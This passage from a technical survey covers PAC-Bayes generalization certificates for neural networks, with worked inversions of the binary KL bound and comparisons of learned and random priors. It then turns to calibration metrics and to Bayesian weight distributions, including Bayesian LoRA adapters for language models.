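García-Pérez and colleagues give a reason to adjust η even if the only aim is a good certificate. The certificate concerns the error rate, but training uses the rescaled cross-entropy as a surrogate, and the two change by different amounts when Q changes. In their MNIST runs, the error rate was about 3.5 times the surrogate loss, so reducing the surrogate by 0.01 lowers the error rate by about 0.035. Using the surrogate in place of the error rate therefore gives this improvement too little weight relative to the KL penalty.

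At any given Q, the gradient of a training objective is a weighted sum of two gradients, b_L times that of the surrogate loss and b_K times that of the KL term. Let c_L and c_K be the corresponding weights for an ideal objective that targets the error-rate certificate directly. The direction of a gradient step depends only on the ratio of the two weights, so multiplying the KL term by

η = c_K b_L / (c_L b_K)

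makes the two directions equal. If the ideal weights are c_L = 3.5 and c_K = 1, and the training objective uses b_L = b_K = 1, then η = 0.29. If the training objective instead gives the KL term a weight of only b_K = 0.2, then η = 1.43. The right η can thus exceed 1, which is why García-Pérez and colleagues speak of "modulating" the KL term instead of attenuating it.

They tested the argument with three objectives derived from different bounds. Each objective already corrected for the ratio between the error rate and the surrogate. Without η, the objectives gave error-rate certificates of 0.345, 0.329 and 0.325. With a tuned η, all three gave 0.315. For two of them, the KL divergence per example fell from 0.164 to 0.117 and from 0.136 to 0.114, as expected with η above 1.

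The formula does not give η in advance, because the ideal weights depend on the Q that training is meant to find, so in practice one still has to search over values of η. Even the matching η guarantees only that the objective is flat at the desired Q. García-Pérez and colleagues consider it reasonable to assume that a good solution is also a minimum of the objective, but they do not prove it.

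## Training on a bound and certifying the randomized predictor

The certificates in the previous section come from the PAC-Bayes-kl inequality, which Langford and Seeger proved in 2001 and Maurer sharpened in 2004. Fix a prior Q0 and a failure probability δ, then collect a training set S of n examples. With probability at least 1 − δ, every distribution Q over the weights satisfies

kl(L̂_S(Q)||L(Q)) ≤ K, where K = [KL(Q||Q0) + log(2√n/δ)]/n.

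The left side is the two-coin divergence between the expected training loss, which we can estimate, and the expected loss on new data, which we cannot observe. K limits how far apart the two losses can be, and it grows as Q moves away from Q0 and shrinks as n grows.

The loss must lie between 0 and 1, so the inequality covers the zero-one loss but not raw cross-entropy. The examples must be independent draws from one distribution, and the guarantee applies only to new data from that distribution. Q0 must not depend on S. It may depend on other data, and *Data-dependent PAC-Bayes priors via differential privacy* (2018) notes that it may also depend on the distribution that S comes from. García-Pérez and colleagues also require n ≥ 8. Any procedure may choose Q after looking at S. The probability is over the draw of S, so with δ = 0.025 the inequality fails for at most one training set in forty.

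### Why it holds for every Q at once

If we fix a network w before seeing the training set S, its errors on S behave like n independent flips of a coin with bias L(w), so its training error is usually close to L(w). Maurer made this precise by showing that the average of exp(n kl(L̂_S(w)||L(w))) over training sets is at most 2√n. The inequality follows from this bound in four steps.

1. Average this exponential over networks drawn from Q0, and call the result A(S). Since Q0 does not depend on S, we can swap the two averages, so the average of A(S) over training sets is also at most 2√n.
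2. By Markov's inequality, A(S) is at most 2√n/δ with probability at least 1 − δ. This event involves only S and Q0, and Q has not appeared yet.
3. For any Q and any function φ of the weights, E_Q[φ] ≤ KL(Q||Q0) + log E_{Q0}[exp(φ)]. This is the change-of-measure inequality, and it follows from Jensen's inequality. Setting φ(w) = n kl(L̂_S(w)||L(w)) makes the right side at most KL(Q||Q0) + log(2√n/δ).
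4. The function kl is convex, so kl(L̂_S(Q)||L(Q)) is at most the average of kl(L̂_S(w)||L(w)) over Q. Dividing by n completes the proof.

Step 3 holds for all Q at once with no added probability of failure, so we can search for the best Q on the same data. The KL divergence accounts for the search. Suppose that Q0 spreads its probability evenly over 1,000 networks and Q puts all of its probability on the one with the fewest training errors. Then KL(Q||Q0) is log 1,000, or 6.9 nats. With a million networks, it would be 13.8 nats.

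### Solving for the population loss

The unknown L(Q) appears inside logarithms, so no simple formula isolates it. The usual way to get one is to replace kl(q||p) with a simpler lower bound.

Pinsker's inequality, kl(q||p) ≥ 2(p − q)², gives the **classic bound**:

L(Q) ≤ L̂_S(Q) + √(K/2).

A refined version, kl(q||p) ≥ (p − q)²/(2p) for q < p, gives L(Q) ≤ L̂_S(Q) + √(2 L(Q) K). L(Q) is now on both sides, but the expression is quadratic in √L(Q). Solving it gives the **quadratic bound** of Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues:

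L(Q) ≤ (√(L̂_S(Q) + K/2) + √(K/2))².

Alternatively, √(2 L(Q) K) is at most λL(Q)/2 + K/λ for any positive λ. This gives the **lambda bound** of Thiemann and colleagues, which holds for all λ between 0 and 2 at once:

L(Q) ≤ L̂_S(Q)/(1 − λ/2) + K/(λ(1 − λ/2)).

At the best λ, the lambda bound equals the quadratic bound, so its only advantage is that the loss and the KL divergence enter it as a weighted sum.

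The classic and quadratic bounds differ in the factor in front of (p − q)², which is 2 in the classic bound and 1/(2p) in the quadratic bound. A larger factor rules out more values of L(Q), and 1/(2p) is larger than 2 only when p is below 1/4. The quadratic bound is therefore tighter when the resulting bound is below 1/4 and looser when it is above.

The difference is greatest for networks that make almost no training errors. *Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling* (2026) points out that with zero training errors, the exact solution is 1 − e^(−K), which is close to K, while the classic bound gives √(K/2). For K = 0.001, the exact solution is 0.001, the quadratic bound gives 0.002, and the classic bound gives 0.022.

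### From bounds to training objectives

Each formula becomes a training objective when a differentiable loss replaces the error rate. The bounded cross-entropy of Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues is

−log(max(p, p_min)) / log(1/p_min),

where p is the probability of the correct label and p_min is 0.00001. It is 0 for p = 1, 0.06 for p = 0.5, 0.4 for p = 0.01 and 1 for anything at or below p_min. Training then uses the reparameterization trick as before, with one of the three bounds in place of the weighted sum of loss and KL divergence. For the lambda objective, training alternates between updating Q and updating λ.

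The argument of García-Pérez and colleagues about the direction of the gradient applies here too, since for training it matters more than the formula's value. They therefore differentiate the exact solution B, even though it has no formula. Its gradient is proportional to

log[B(1 − L̂)/(L̂(1 − B))] ∇L̂ + ∇K,

where L̂ is short for L̂_S(Q). At L̂ = 0.0951 and K = 0.1385, the values in the example below, the exact gradient weights the loss 1.48 times as heavily as K. The classic formula weights it 1.05 times as heavily and the quadratic one 0.79 times. Both therefore penalize the KL divergence too much at this point, which is one reason for tuning η.

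### Computing a certificate

The final value of the training objective does not certify the error rate, because the objective uses the bounded cross-entropy and a noisy estimate of its average. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues therefore compute the certificate separately, with Langford and Caruana's procedure. In one example, they trained a fully connected network with two hidden layers of 600 units and about 838,000 weights on 60,000 MNIST images, using the quadratic objective and a prior centered at random weights.

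1. **Draw networks.** The expected training error L̂_S(Q) is an average over infinitely many networks. Draw m = 150,000 networks from the finished Q and average their training errors. The result is about 0.0927.
2. **Allow for unlucky draws.** With probability at least 1 − δ′ over the draws, the kl divergence between this average and L̂_S(Q) is at most log(2/δ′)/m. For δ′ = 0.01 this is 0.000035, and the largest L̂_S(Q) it allows is 0.0951.
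3. **Compute K.** The KL divergence is about 8,300 nats, or 0.1383 per example. With δ = 0.025, the term log(2√n/δ) is 9.9 nats, or 0.0002 per example, so K is 0.1385.
4. **Invert the binary KL.** Find the largest p for which kl(0.0951||p) is at most 0.1385. The divergence increases with p above 0.0951, so a computer can close in on the answer. It is 0.123 at p = 0.30, which is too low, and 0.175 at p = 0.35, which is too high. The solution is about 0.3155.

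The certificate is therefore 31.55%, and it holds with probability at least 1 − δ − δ′ = 96.5%. The publication reports 0.0951 but not 0.0927, the value step 2 would need to produce 0.0951. Inverting 0.0951 directly reproduces the published certificate, so 0.0951 appears to include the allowance for sampling already.

The randomized predictor's test error was 9.21%, less than a third of the certificate. Almost all of the gap comes from the KL divergence, even though the divergence is only 0.01 nats per weight.

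The relaxed formulas give higher values for the same network. The right column shows a case with a small loss and a small K, which is typical when the prior is learned from data.

| | L̂ = 0.0951, K = 0.1385 | L̂ = 0.02, K = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact inversion | 0.3155 | 0.0269 |
| Classic | 0.358 | 0.0424 |
| Quadratic | 0.447 | 0.0274 |
| L̂ + K + √(2L̂K) | 0.396 | 0.0273 |

The last row is a bound by García-Pérez and colleagues that is always tighter than the quadratic one. The classic formula is the tightest of the relaxations in the left column, where every result exceeds 1/4, but by far the loosest in the right column.

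With only 1,000 draws, step 2 would raise the training error from 0.0927 to 0.125, and the certificate would be 0.357. Counting each image as a separate sample would not avoid this. *Certifying Whether to Adapt* (2026) warns that if each drawn network processes all n examples, K draws provide only K independent samples. The draws must also be new, because networks that helped to choose Q would make its training error look too low.

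### The first certificates for neural networks

When Langford and Caruana used this procedure in 2001, they chose how much noise to add to each weight with a sensitivity analysis. In 2017, Dziugaite and Roy minimized essentially the classic bound and obtained the first certificates below 100% for networks with many more weights than training examples. Researchers call such bounds non-vacuous, since a bound of 100% or more on an error rate gives no information.

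Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues kept this certification procedure and changed the training objective and the prior. The table shows their results for the fully connected network on ten-class MNIST, with a random prior and with a prior learned from half of the images. The variational objective uses η = 0.1.

| Prior | Objective | KL per example | Training error | Certificate | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
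| Random | Classic | .0810 | .1531 | .3304 | .1411 |
| Random | Quadratic | .1383 | .0951 | .3155 | .0921 |
| Random | Lambda | .1856 | .0742 | .3275 | .0732 |
| Random | Variational | .6857 | .0235 | .5516 | .0293 |
| Learned | Classic | .0001 | .0247 | .0284 | .0230 |
| Learned | Quadratic | .0010 | .0204 | .0279 | .0202 |
| Learned | Lambda | .0054 | .0178 | .0354 | .0196 |
| Learned | Variational | .0704 | .0090 | .0968 | .0179 |

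Learning the prior reduced the best certificate from .3155 to .0279, while the choice among the three bounds changed it by less than .015.

The quadratic objective gave the best certificate with both priors, even though the classic formula has the lower value for a network like the one in the worked example. This supports the argument that the gradient's direction matters more than the formula's value. The variational objective, however, always had the lowest test error.

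Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues also used the certificate to choose settings such as the learning rate and the width of the prior. In more than 600 runs on a tenth of the MNIST training images, networks with lower certificates usually had lower test errors. Choosing the prior's width this way weakens the bound slightly, as it did for Langford and Caruana, because it adds the logarithm of the number of settings to the numerator of K. For 1,000 settings, this is 6.9 nats, or 0.0002 per example with 30,000 examples.

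### How a learned prior keeps the guarantee

*Conditionally Gaussian PAC-Bayes* (2021) writes out the bound for a prior trained on part of the data. Split the data into S_1 and S_2, train the prior on S_1, and use S_2, with n_2 examples, for everything else:

kl(L̂_{S_2}(Q)||L(Q)) ≤ [KL(Q||Q0) + log(2√n_2/δ)]/n_2.

Q can still learn from all the data, including S_2, because the inequality holds for every Q. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues train Q this way and call the approach self-certified learning, since no examples are set aside only for testing.

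The location of the prior can determine whether a bound is useful. *Information on trajectories* (2026) put a narrow Gaussian Q around the 650 trained last-layer weights of an image network with fixed features. It then computed a bound from the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, which were not used in training. With the prior centered at zero, the bound was 41.7, which is useless because an error rate cannot exceed 1. With the same data, Q and theorem but the prior centered at the trained weights, the bound was 0.153, and the held-out error was 0.078.

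### Is it just a held-out test?

The usual way to certify a network is to train it on some of the data and count its errors on the rest. For one fixed network and n_2 held-out examples, a Chernoff bound gives kl(held-out error||true error) ≤ log(1/δ)/n_2. This bound has no KL divergence from a prior because the network was chosen without using the held-out examples. García-Pérez and colleagues leave learned priors out of their study because on harder tasks such as CIFAR-10 the method "becomes equivalent to a train-test split pipeline" with extra complexity. They observe that in the experiments of Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues, Q hardly moves away from its prior and predicts no better than the prior does.

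The CIFAR-10 results for the largest network, which has 15 layers, mostly support this criticism. The prior's mean came from 70% of the 50,000 training images, which left 15,000 for the certificate. The network at that mean had a test error of .1490. If it had that error on the 15,000 images too, a Chernoff bound at the same 96.5% confidence would be about .157.

| Objective | Test error of Q | Certificate for Q |
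|---|---|---|
| Classic | .1475 | .1667 |
| Quadratic | .1463 | .1806 |
| Lambda | .1437 | .2121 |
| Variational, η = 0.1 | .1413 | .5572 |

The held-out test would give a better guarantee than any of the four certificates. With the classic objective, Q classifies only 15 more of the 10,000 test images correctly than the prior network does. With the variational objective it classifies 77 more correctly, but the certificate is useless in practice. Q's predictions improve with the last 15,000 images, but the KL penalty raises the certificate by more than this improvement lowers it.

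The published certificates may also be slightly too low. A certificate of .1667 allows a K of only about .0005, but the term log(2√n_2/δ)/n_2 alone is .0006 when n_2 = 15,000. The published figures fit the formula if n is the full 50,000. With 15,000, the certificate would be about .171. The same correction would raise the MNIST certificate from .0279 to at least about .0285. For comparison, a held-out bound on the MNIST prior network, with 30,000 images and an error of .0202, would be about .022.

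The case for learned priors is stronger when data is scarce, because holding out examples then hurts training more. In *Progress in Self-Certified Neural Networks*, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues compared PAC-Bayes certificates with held-out bounds on four datasets, removing up to 98% of the examples. The two were similar on the full datasets, but the certificates were significantly tighter once at least 75% of the data was removed. On the two smallest datasets, Spambase and Bioresponse, the held-out bounds rose to between 0.7 and 0.8, while the certificates stayed below 0.2 on Spambase and 0.5 on Bioresponse.

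Part of that advantage comes from the size of the test set. The held-out method reserved 10% of the data, which is nine examples when Spambase is cut to 92. Even with no errors on nine examples, the Chernoff bound is 0.31. The PAC-Bayes method reserved between 20% and 50% of the data for its certificate. With no errors on 46 held-out examples, the Chernoff bound would fall to 0.07, but the network would have only 46 left to learn from. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues report similar results with 20% held out, which is still less than their own method could use. They also note that Foong and colleagues found PAC-Bayes bounds to be at best about as tight as held-out bounds on artificial one-dimensional data.

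Another defense of bounds with learned priors is that they can help explain generalization. *On the role of data in PAC-Bayes bounds* (2020) argues that a held-out bound cannot explain why a network generalizes, since it would be just as valid for any network. A bound with a learned prior depends on how far the remaining data moves Q, so it can support an argument about the stability of training. This gives theorists a reason to study such bounds, but it does not help a user who only wants the smallest guaranteed error rate.

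### Certificates with a random prior

Without learned priors, the certificate depends on how well training balances errors against KL divergence. García-Pérez and colleagues trained the same kind of MNIST network with three objectives. The certificate was .425 with the quadratic objective, .356 with the exact gradient, and .335 with their own formula, L̂ + K + √(2L̂K). The corrections described in the previous section lowered all three certificates to .315.

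These numbers do not improve on the older study, where the quadratic objective reached .3155. García-Pérez and colleagues got a much worse result with nominally the same objective, so the two studies probably differ in tuning. Their comparison shows that the new objectives help under their own training settings, but not that they beat a well-tuned quadratic objective. The two best certificates suggest that about .315 is hard to improve on for this network and this kind of prior.

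On CIFAR-10, their best certificate was .738, for a four-layer network with 9,946 parameters. Random guessing has an error of .9, so the certificate guarantees some learning, and they describe it as the first such result for CIFAR-10. The upper bound on the network's training error was .587. A version with 315,722 parameters had a certificate of .758. Larger networks gave no useful bound because training left Q equal to the prior.

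García-Pérez and colleagues blame the KL divergence, which grows with the number of weights even if the data constrains only a few combinations of them. They think PAC-Bayes theory in its current form is very unlikely to explain why deep learning works.

### Reusing the data that trained the prior

Splitting the data discards information. If 35,000 images train the prior and 15,000 evaluate the bound, K has 15,000 in its denominator, and a prior trained on 35,000 images gets no more credit for reliability than one trained on 350. *Recursive PAC-Bayes* (2024) recovers this information by splitting the loss:

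L(Q) = [L(Q) − γL(Q0)] + γL(Q0), with γ between 0 and 1.

The last term is the loss of the prior, which can be bounded in the same way using earlier data, and so on back to a first prior that used no data. The bracket is an excess loss that varies little from example to example when Q and Q0 make the same mistakes, so a small final batch can estimate it precisely. The basic PAC-Bayes-kl inequality does not account for this variance, so the method needs a different inequality for the bracket. The textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) explains that ordinary prior updates lose confidence information at every step, and presents the recursion as the solution.

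With differential privacy, the prior can be trained on all the data, without a split. A training procedure is ε-differentially private if replacing any one example changes the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most e^ε. A prior trained this way depends so little on each example that it behaves almost as if it were independent of the data. Dziugaite and Roy introduced this approach in 2018, training a prior on the whole MNIST training set by adding noise to gradient descent. One setting had a test error of .12 and a certificate of .21, and another had an error of .06 and a certificate of .65. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues point out that Dziugaite and Roy's privacy argument applied only in the limit of infinitely long training.

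*From Privacy to Generalization* (Lampert, Cairney-Leeming and Zakerinia, 2026) makes the approach practical for networks trained with DP-SGD, a form of gradient descent that limits the size of each example's gradient and adds noise to the sum. The paper bounds the max-information I, which measures how strongly the trained prior depends on its training set. If an event has probability δ when the prior is independent of the data, its probability for the learned prior is at most e^I δ + β, where β is a small added probability. Keeping the overall failure probability the same requires a smaller δ, which adds roughly I to the numerator of K.

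For purely ε-private training, their bound on I is the smaller of nε and

nε²/8 + ε√((n/2) log(1/β)).

With n = 50,000, ε = 0.1 and β = 0.01, this is 96 nats, or .0019 per example. The earlier result of Dwork and colleagues gives 286 nats. At ε = 1 the new bound is about 6,600 nats, or .13 per example, almost as much as the KL divergence of the MNIST network with a random prior. The method therefore needs strong privacy, which usually makes the prior less accurate. DP-SGD does not satisfy the pure definition, so Lampert and colleagues derive separate bounds for the weaker definitions it does satisfy. With these, they obtain non-vacuous bounds for networks with up to 13 million trainable parameters.

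### Removing redundant weights from the KL term

Different weights can compute the same function, but the KL divergence between Q and the prior depends on which weights are used. For example, a network with one ReLU unit computes w_2 max(w_1 x, 0). Multiplying w_1 by 100 and dividing w_2 by 100 leaves the output unchanged but moves Q far from a prior centered at zero. Rouchouse, Gonon and colleagues (2025), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds*, prove that the PAC-Bayes bound stays valid if the KL divergence compares distributions over functions, or over any intermediate description of the weights that still determines the function. Merging equivalent weights in this way never increases the divergence. *PAC–Bayes Bounds on Quotient Parameter Spaces* (2026) proves a similar result for spaces in which each point represents a class of equivalent weights.

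The lowest of these divergences is hard to compute, even for Gaussians. Rouchouse and colleagues instead minimize the ordinary KL divergence over rescalings of the units, using an algorithm that provably finds the minimum. In their experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10, this typically cut the divergence to a quarter of its original value and the bound to half, which turned some vacuous bounds into useful ones. The bound would be expected to halve when the KL term dominates, because the classic bound depends on the square root of that term.

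### Certificates without a weight distribution

Some recent certificates drop Q entirely and cover the ordinary network that a user would deploy, which a bound on L(Q) does not. *Bound to Disagree* (2026) certifies a network through a surrogate model that is easier to bound. Göring, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Escaping Parameter Space*, use a nearest-neighbor classifier as the surrogate. They split the training data into five parts and, for each part, train a network on the other four. The certificate adds upper bounds on three quantities:

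- how often a nearest-neighbor rule, applied to the last hidden layer of that network, mislabels the part left out;
- how often this rule disagrees with the network itself;
- how often the network disagrees with the final one, which trains on all the data, measured on separate unlabeled inputs.

If the final network makes a mistake, at least one of these three things must have happened, so the sum bounds its error rate. Each bound uses the same KL inversion as a PAC-Bayes certificate, but K contains only logarithmic terms. The best certificates are 2.6% on MNIST, 12.4% on CIFAR-10 and 44.6% on CIFAR-100.

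The CIFAR-10 figure is lower than the 16.7% that Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues report, although the networks differ. The MNIST figure is higher than the 1.55% they report for their convolutional network. Göring and colleagues also have to train six networks and need extra unlabeled data. Their certificate is a form of held-out test, because any network it evaluates on labeled examples was trained without those examples. One could bound such a network's error directly from the examples left out of its training, which would replace the first two terms with a single smaller one. The nearest-neighbor rule is useful for diagnosis because it separates errors in the learned features from errors in the final layer.

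## What the distribution adds in accuracy and calibration

A risk certificate bounds a classifier's overall error rate, but a doctor reading one scan also wants to know how likely the classifier is to be wrong about that scan. Most experiments with weight distributions therefore measure calibration as well as accuracy.

### Measuring calibration

A classifier's confidence in a prediction is the probability it assigns to the label it outputs. The classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches its success rate, so that about 80% of the predictions it makes with a confidence of 0.8 are correct. If fewer are correct, it is overconfident.

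The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, sort the test predictions into bins by confidence, usually 15 of them, and take the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin. ECE is the average gap, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin:

ECE = Σ (n_k/N) |accuracy_k − confidence_k|,

where bin k holds n_k of the N predictions. Here is an example with two bins.

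| Predictions | Average confidence | Correct | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0.95 | 51 | 0.85 | 0.10 |
| 40 | 0.65 | 28 | 0.70 | 0.05 |

The ECE is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08. Overall confidence (0.83) exceeds overall accuracy (0.79) by only 0.04 because the classifier is overconfident in one bin and underconfident in the other.

A useless classifier can have a low ECE. If a test has two equally common labels, always giving each a probability of 0.5 is perfectly calibrated. Samplawski and colleagues got a result close to this when they fine-tuned a language model with 0.6 billion weights on 640 questions with two possible answers. With BLoB, the Gaussian method from the section on Monte Carlo averaging, the ECE was 0.016, but the accuracy was 50.1% and the log loss was 0.694, about the same as always predicting 0.5. Ordinary fine-tuning reached an accuracy of 57.4%, with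 an ECE of 0.401 and a log loss of 3.98.

ECE is also noisy on small test sets. In a bin of 20 predictions with a confidence of 0.8, a perfectly calibrated classifier's accuracy typically differs from 0.8 by about 0.07. These errors do not cancel across bins because ECE adds up absolute gaps.

Experiments therefore usually report the log loss too, which depends on both accuracy and calibration. Some add the Brier score, which sums the squared differences between the predicted probabilities and the ideal ones (1 for the correct label and 0 for the others). With two labels, if the correct one gets a probability of 0.1, the Brier score is 1.62 and the log loss is 2.30. The Brier score never exceeds 2, so a few confident mistakes affect it less than they affect the log loss, which has no upper limit.

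### Two separate gains

A weight distribution can help in two ways. Training under weight noise may lead to better mean weights, and averaging over weight draws may improve the predictions further. Comparing the averaged predictor with the mean-weight predictor separates the two effects, because the mean-weight predictor benefits from the training but uses no draws.

Shen and colleagues made this comparison for image networks trained with IVON, the variational optimizer that estimates each weight's spread from the curvature of the loss. Their baseline was stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which learns a single value for each weight. Each cell below gives the accuracy in percent, followed by the ECE.

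| Dataset and network | SGD | IVON, mean weights | IVON, 64 draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 76.63 / .038 | 77.30 / .035 | 77.46 / .022 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 74.46 / .113 | 74.51 / .152 | 75.14 / .021 |
| TinyImageNet, ResNet-18 | 61.39 / .138 | 62.41 / .150 | 62.68 / .019 |
| TinyImageNet, PreResNet-110 | 59.39 / .176 | 60.85 / .053 | 61.25 / .049 |
| TinyImageNet, ResNet-20 | 51.08 / .020 | 50.71 / .020 | 50.85 / .060 |

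On ImageNet, about four fifths of the accuracy gain comes from training, and about four fifths of the calibration gain comes from averaging. The accuracy gain is modest compared with the variation between SGD runs, which had a standard deviation of 0.45 points.

Not all of the other rows follow this pattern. With ResNet-18, the network using the mean weights was more overconfident than the SGD network, and only averaging corrected this. With PreResNet-110, nearly all of the improvement in calibration came from training. With ResNet-20, the smallest of the networks, SGD was slightly more accurate, and averaging tripled the calibration error.

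Random changes to the weights raise the loss most where it curves sharply, so training on the expected loss favors regions where the loss is flat. Shen and colleagues suspect that this partly explains the higher accuracy of the mean weights.

Averaging improves calibration mainly by lowering confidence. Suppose two networks choosing between labels A and B give A probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3. Their confidences are 0.9 in A and 0.7 in B, an average of 0.8, but the averaged predictor's confidence is 0.6. It can't exceed the average confidence of the drawn networks, because no label's probability is higher than a network's confidence. This helps an overconfident network, but it can make a calibrated one underconfident, which probably explains the ResNet-20 result.

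Averaging can also reduce accuracy. A small recurrent network classified 89.6% of film reviews correctly with IVON's mean weights and 87.7% when averaging over 64 weight draws, though the second figure varied by about a percentage point between runs.

Shen and colleagues also trained GPT-2 language models from scratch. The largest, with 773 million weights, had a perplexity on held-out text of 12.6 with IVON and 13.0 with AdamW, the standard optimizer. The difference in loss is 0.03 nats per token, compared with 0.11 nats from increasing the model from 355 to 773 million weights with AdamW, which lowered the perplexity from 14.5 to 13.0. The comparison between optimizers may favor IVON slightly, because its settings came from a search on a smaller model while AdamW's came from earlier work.

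These results date from 2024, and later evidence on IVON is mixed. It was among the weakest methods in the 2026 comparison by Cheng, Odgers and Fortuin. Much of the research on weight distributions has since moved from training whole networks to fine-tuning pretrained language models.

### Other ways to get draws

Variational training is only one way to get a distribution over weights. Several older methods start from ordinary training and differ in how they draw the weights.

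- **Dropout at test time.** Leaving dropout on for predictions gives a different random subnetwork on every pass, so Q is a distribution over which units are active.
- **The Laplace approximation.** After ordinary training, a Gaussian centered at the trained weights takes its widths from the curvature of the loss, so it is narrow where the loss rises steeply. In the one-weight model, this gives the same Q as variational training, because the loss there is exactly quadratic.
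- **Averaging along the training path.** A method called SWAG continues training at a constant learning rate, so the weights keep moving around a low-loss region. It then fits a Gaussian to the weights visited and draws from it.
- **Ensembles.** Several networks trained from different random starts form a Q that gives each one equal probability. Samplawski and colleagues describe ensembles as sampling, in principle, from the true posterior. But training runs that minimize a loss need not reach each solution as often as the posterior would require.

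Shen and colleagues compared these methods on CIFAR-10 with a network of 272,000 weights. They used 64 draws for the Gaussian methods and 32 for dropout, which did not improve with more draws. Their Laplace approximation covered only the last layer.

| Method | Accuracy (%) | Log loss | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGD, one network | 91.86 | .288 | .040 |
| Bayes by Backprop | 91.09 | .289 | .053 |
| Laplace, last layer | 91.52 | .284 | .033 |
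| Dropout at test time | 91.85 | .242 | .008 |
| SWAG | 92.45 | .230 | .024 |
| IVON | 92.71 | .219 | .008 |
| Five SGD networks | 93.57 | .198 | .014 |
| Five IVON networks | 94.37 | .179 | .029 |

Bayes by Backprop was less accurate and worse calibrated than SGD. It fits a mean-field Gaussian with the same objective as IVON, and Shen and colleagues started both methods with the same initial spread. The 1.6-point difference in accuracy therefore comes mostly from the optimizer rather than the form of Q, although mean-field Gaussians are prone to underfitting.

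Dropout matched IVON's calibration with no loss of accuracy, and it needs only a standard layer that many networks already contain. An ensemble of five SGD networks beat every method that used a single Gaussian on accuracy and log loss. The ensemble takes five times as much training, but it needs only five passes per prediction, compared with IVON's 64, so it can use less compute overall if the model makes many predictions.

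An ensemble of five IVON networks, which forms a mixture of five Gaussians, had the best accuracy and log loss but a higher ECE than one IVON network. The ensemble was probably underconfident, since averaging predictions lowers confidence while accuracy rises.

A weight distribution should also make a classifier less certain about unfamiliar images. Shen and colleagues gave the CIFAR-10 networks both CIFAR-10 images and photographs of house numbers, then ranked all the images by how uncertain the predictions were. A random house number ranked as more uncertain than a random CIFAR-10 image 86.7% of the time with SGD, 87.0% with Bayes by Backprop, 88.9% with SWAG and 89.2% with IVON. On CIFAR-10 images corrupted with noise, blur and similar defects, IVON did best when the corruption was mild, but SWAG was clearly better when it was severe.

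### Distributions over adapter weights

A mean-field Gaussian over the weights of an eight-billion-weight language model would need eight billion standard deviations. Most current work instead keeps the pretrained weights W_0 fixed and makes only the low-rank adapter BA (LoRA) random. At rank 8, A has eight rows and B has eight columns.

Overconfidence is common in LoRA adapters because people often train them on a few hundred or a few thousand examples. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on six question-answering datasets. With ordinary LoRA, accuracy averaged 85.1% and expected calibration error (ECE) averaged 12.1 percentage points.

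The methods differ in which part of the adapter they make random.

BLoB gives every entry of A its own mean and standard deviation and keeps B deterministic. Each draw uses the weights W_0 + B(A_μ + A_σ∘ε), and training follows Bayes by Backprop. In Zhang and colleagues' setup, the standard deviations add 2.1 million parameters to the adapter's 4.5 million.

ScalaBL keeps both A and B fixed and puts a vector s of random scaling factors between them, so each draw of the weights is W_0 + B diag(s_μ + s_σ∘ε)A. A rank-8 adapter needs only eight standard deviations per layer. Zhang and colleagues also put their on/off switches between A and B.

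*Bayesian-LoRA* (Lin, Guan and colleagues, 2026) makes both LoRA factors, A and B, random. Each factor has a 9 × 9 random matrix U, which trained projections on either side expand to the factor's full size. The method then adds a small amount of further noise. U is a Gaussian draw passed through a normalizing flow, a trained invertible function, so its distribution need not be Gaussian. On one dataset, accuracy was 81.6% with the flow and 79.0% without it.

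Two other methods start from a trained adapter. One applies the Laplace approximation. The other, training-free Bayesianization (TFB), adds Gaussian noise with a single overall scale and uses binary search to find the largest scale that barely changes the loss on the training set.

None of these distributions covers the pretrained weights W_0. With BLoB, any two draws differ by a matrix of the form B(A − A′), so the output of a layer with a rank-8 update can vary in only eight directions. The draws can differ in what the model learned in fine-tuning, but they all share W_0 and any errors in it.

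In the experiments of Zhang and colleagues, training improved calibration more than averaging did, unlike on ImageNet. With the mean weights alone, the average ECE was 4.4 points lower than ordinary LoRA's for BLoB and 4.7 points lower for their own method. Averaging ten draws lowered it by about three more points in each case. Neither method made the model noticeably more accurate. An ensemble of ordinary adapters had the highest average accuracy, 85.8%, but an ECE of 10.2.

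### A benchmark of Bayesian adapters

Samplawski and colleagues argue that the usual tests for these methods are too easy. On a set of hard science questions, fine-tuning raised an eight-billion-weight model's accuracy only from 91.2% to 91.8%. Their benchmark therefore adds tasks where fine-tuning matters more. In one, the model picks which of four formulas matches a plotted curve, and fine-tuning raised accuracy from 67.3% to 96.6%.

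The benchmark uses Alibaba's Qwen3 models, with 0.6 to 14 billion weights for text and 2 to 8 billion for images and text. Every method trains rank-8 adapters, normally for 5,000 steps, and each result is an average over four random seeds. The sampling methods use ten draws, and the ensemble has ten adapters.

One of the baselines is temperature scaling, which has no weight distribution. It divides a finished model's scores by a number T before the softmax and picks the T with the lowest log loss on a validation set. With T = 2, the scores 2, 1 and 0 give probabilities of 0.506, 0.307 and 0.186 instead of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. The predicted label never changes. (This T is unrelated to the temperature of a cold posterior.)

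The table shows accuracy (in percent) and log loss in four of the settings. OpenBookQA consists of elementary science questions. In Winogrande, the model chooses which of two names fills a gap in a sentence.

| Method | OpenBookQA, 8 billion weights | Winogrande, 160 training examples, 8 billion | Winogrande, 2,558 examples, 14 billion | Curves and formulas, 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary LoRA | 92.4 / 0.350 | 71.7 / 3.030 | 84.7 / 1.096 | 96.6 / 0.092 |
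| LoRA with temperature scaling | 92.4 / 0.221 | 71.7 / 0.636 | 84.7 / 0.491 | 96.5 / 0.090 |
| Ensemble | 92.0 / 0.285 | 71.3 / 2.540 | 85.6 / 0.360 | 95.2 / 0.132 |
| Laplace | 92.4 / 0.245 | 71.2 / 0.652 | 84.6 / 0.425 | 96.5 / 0.093 |
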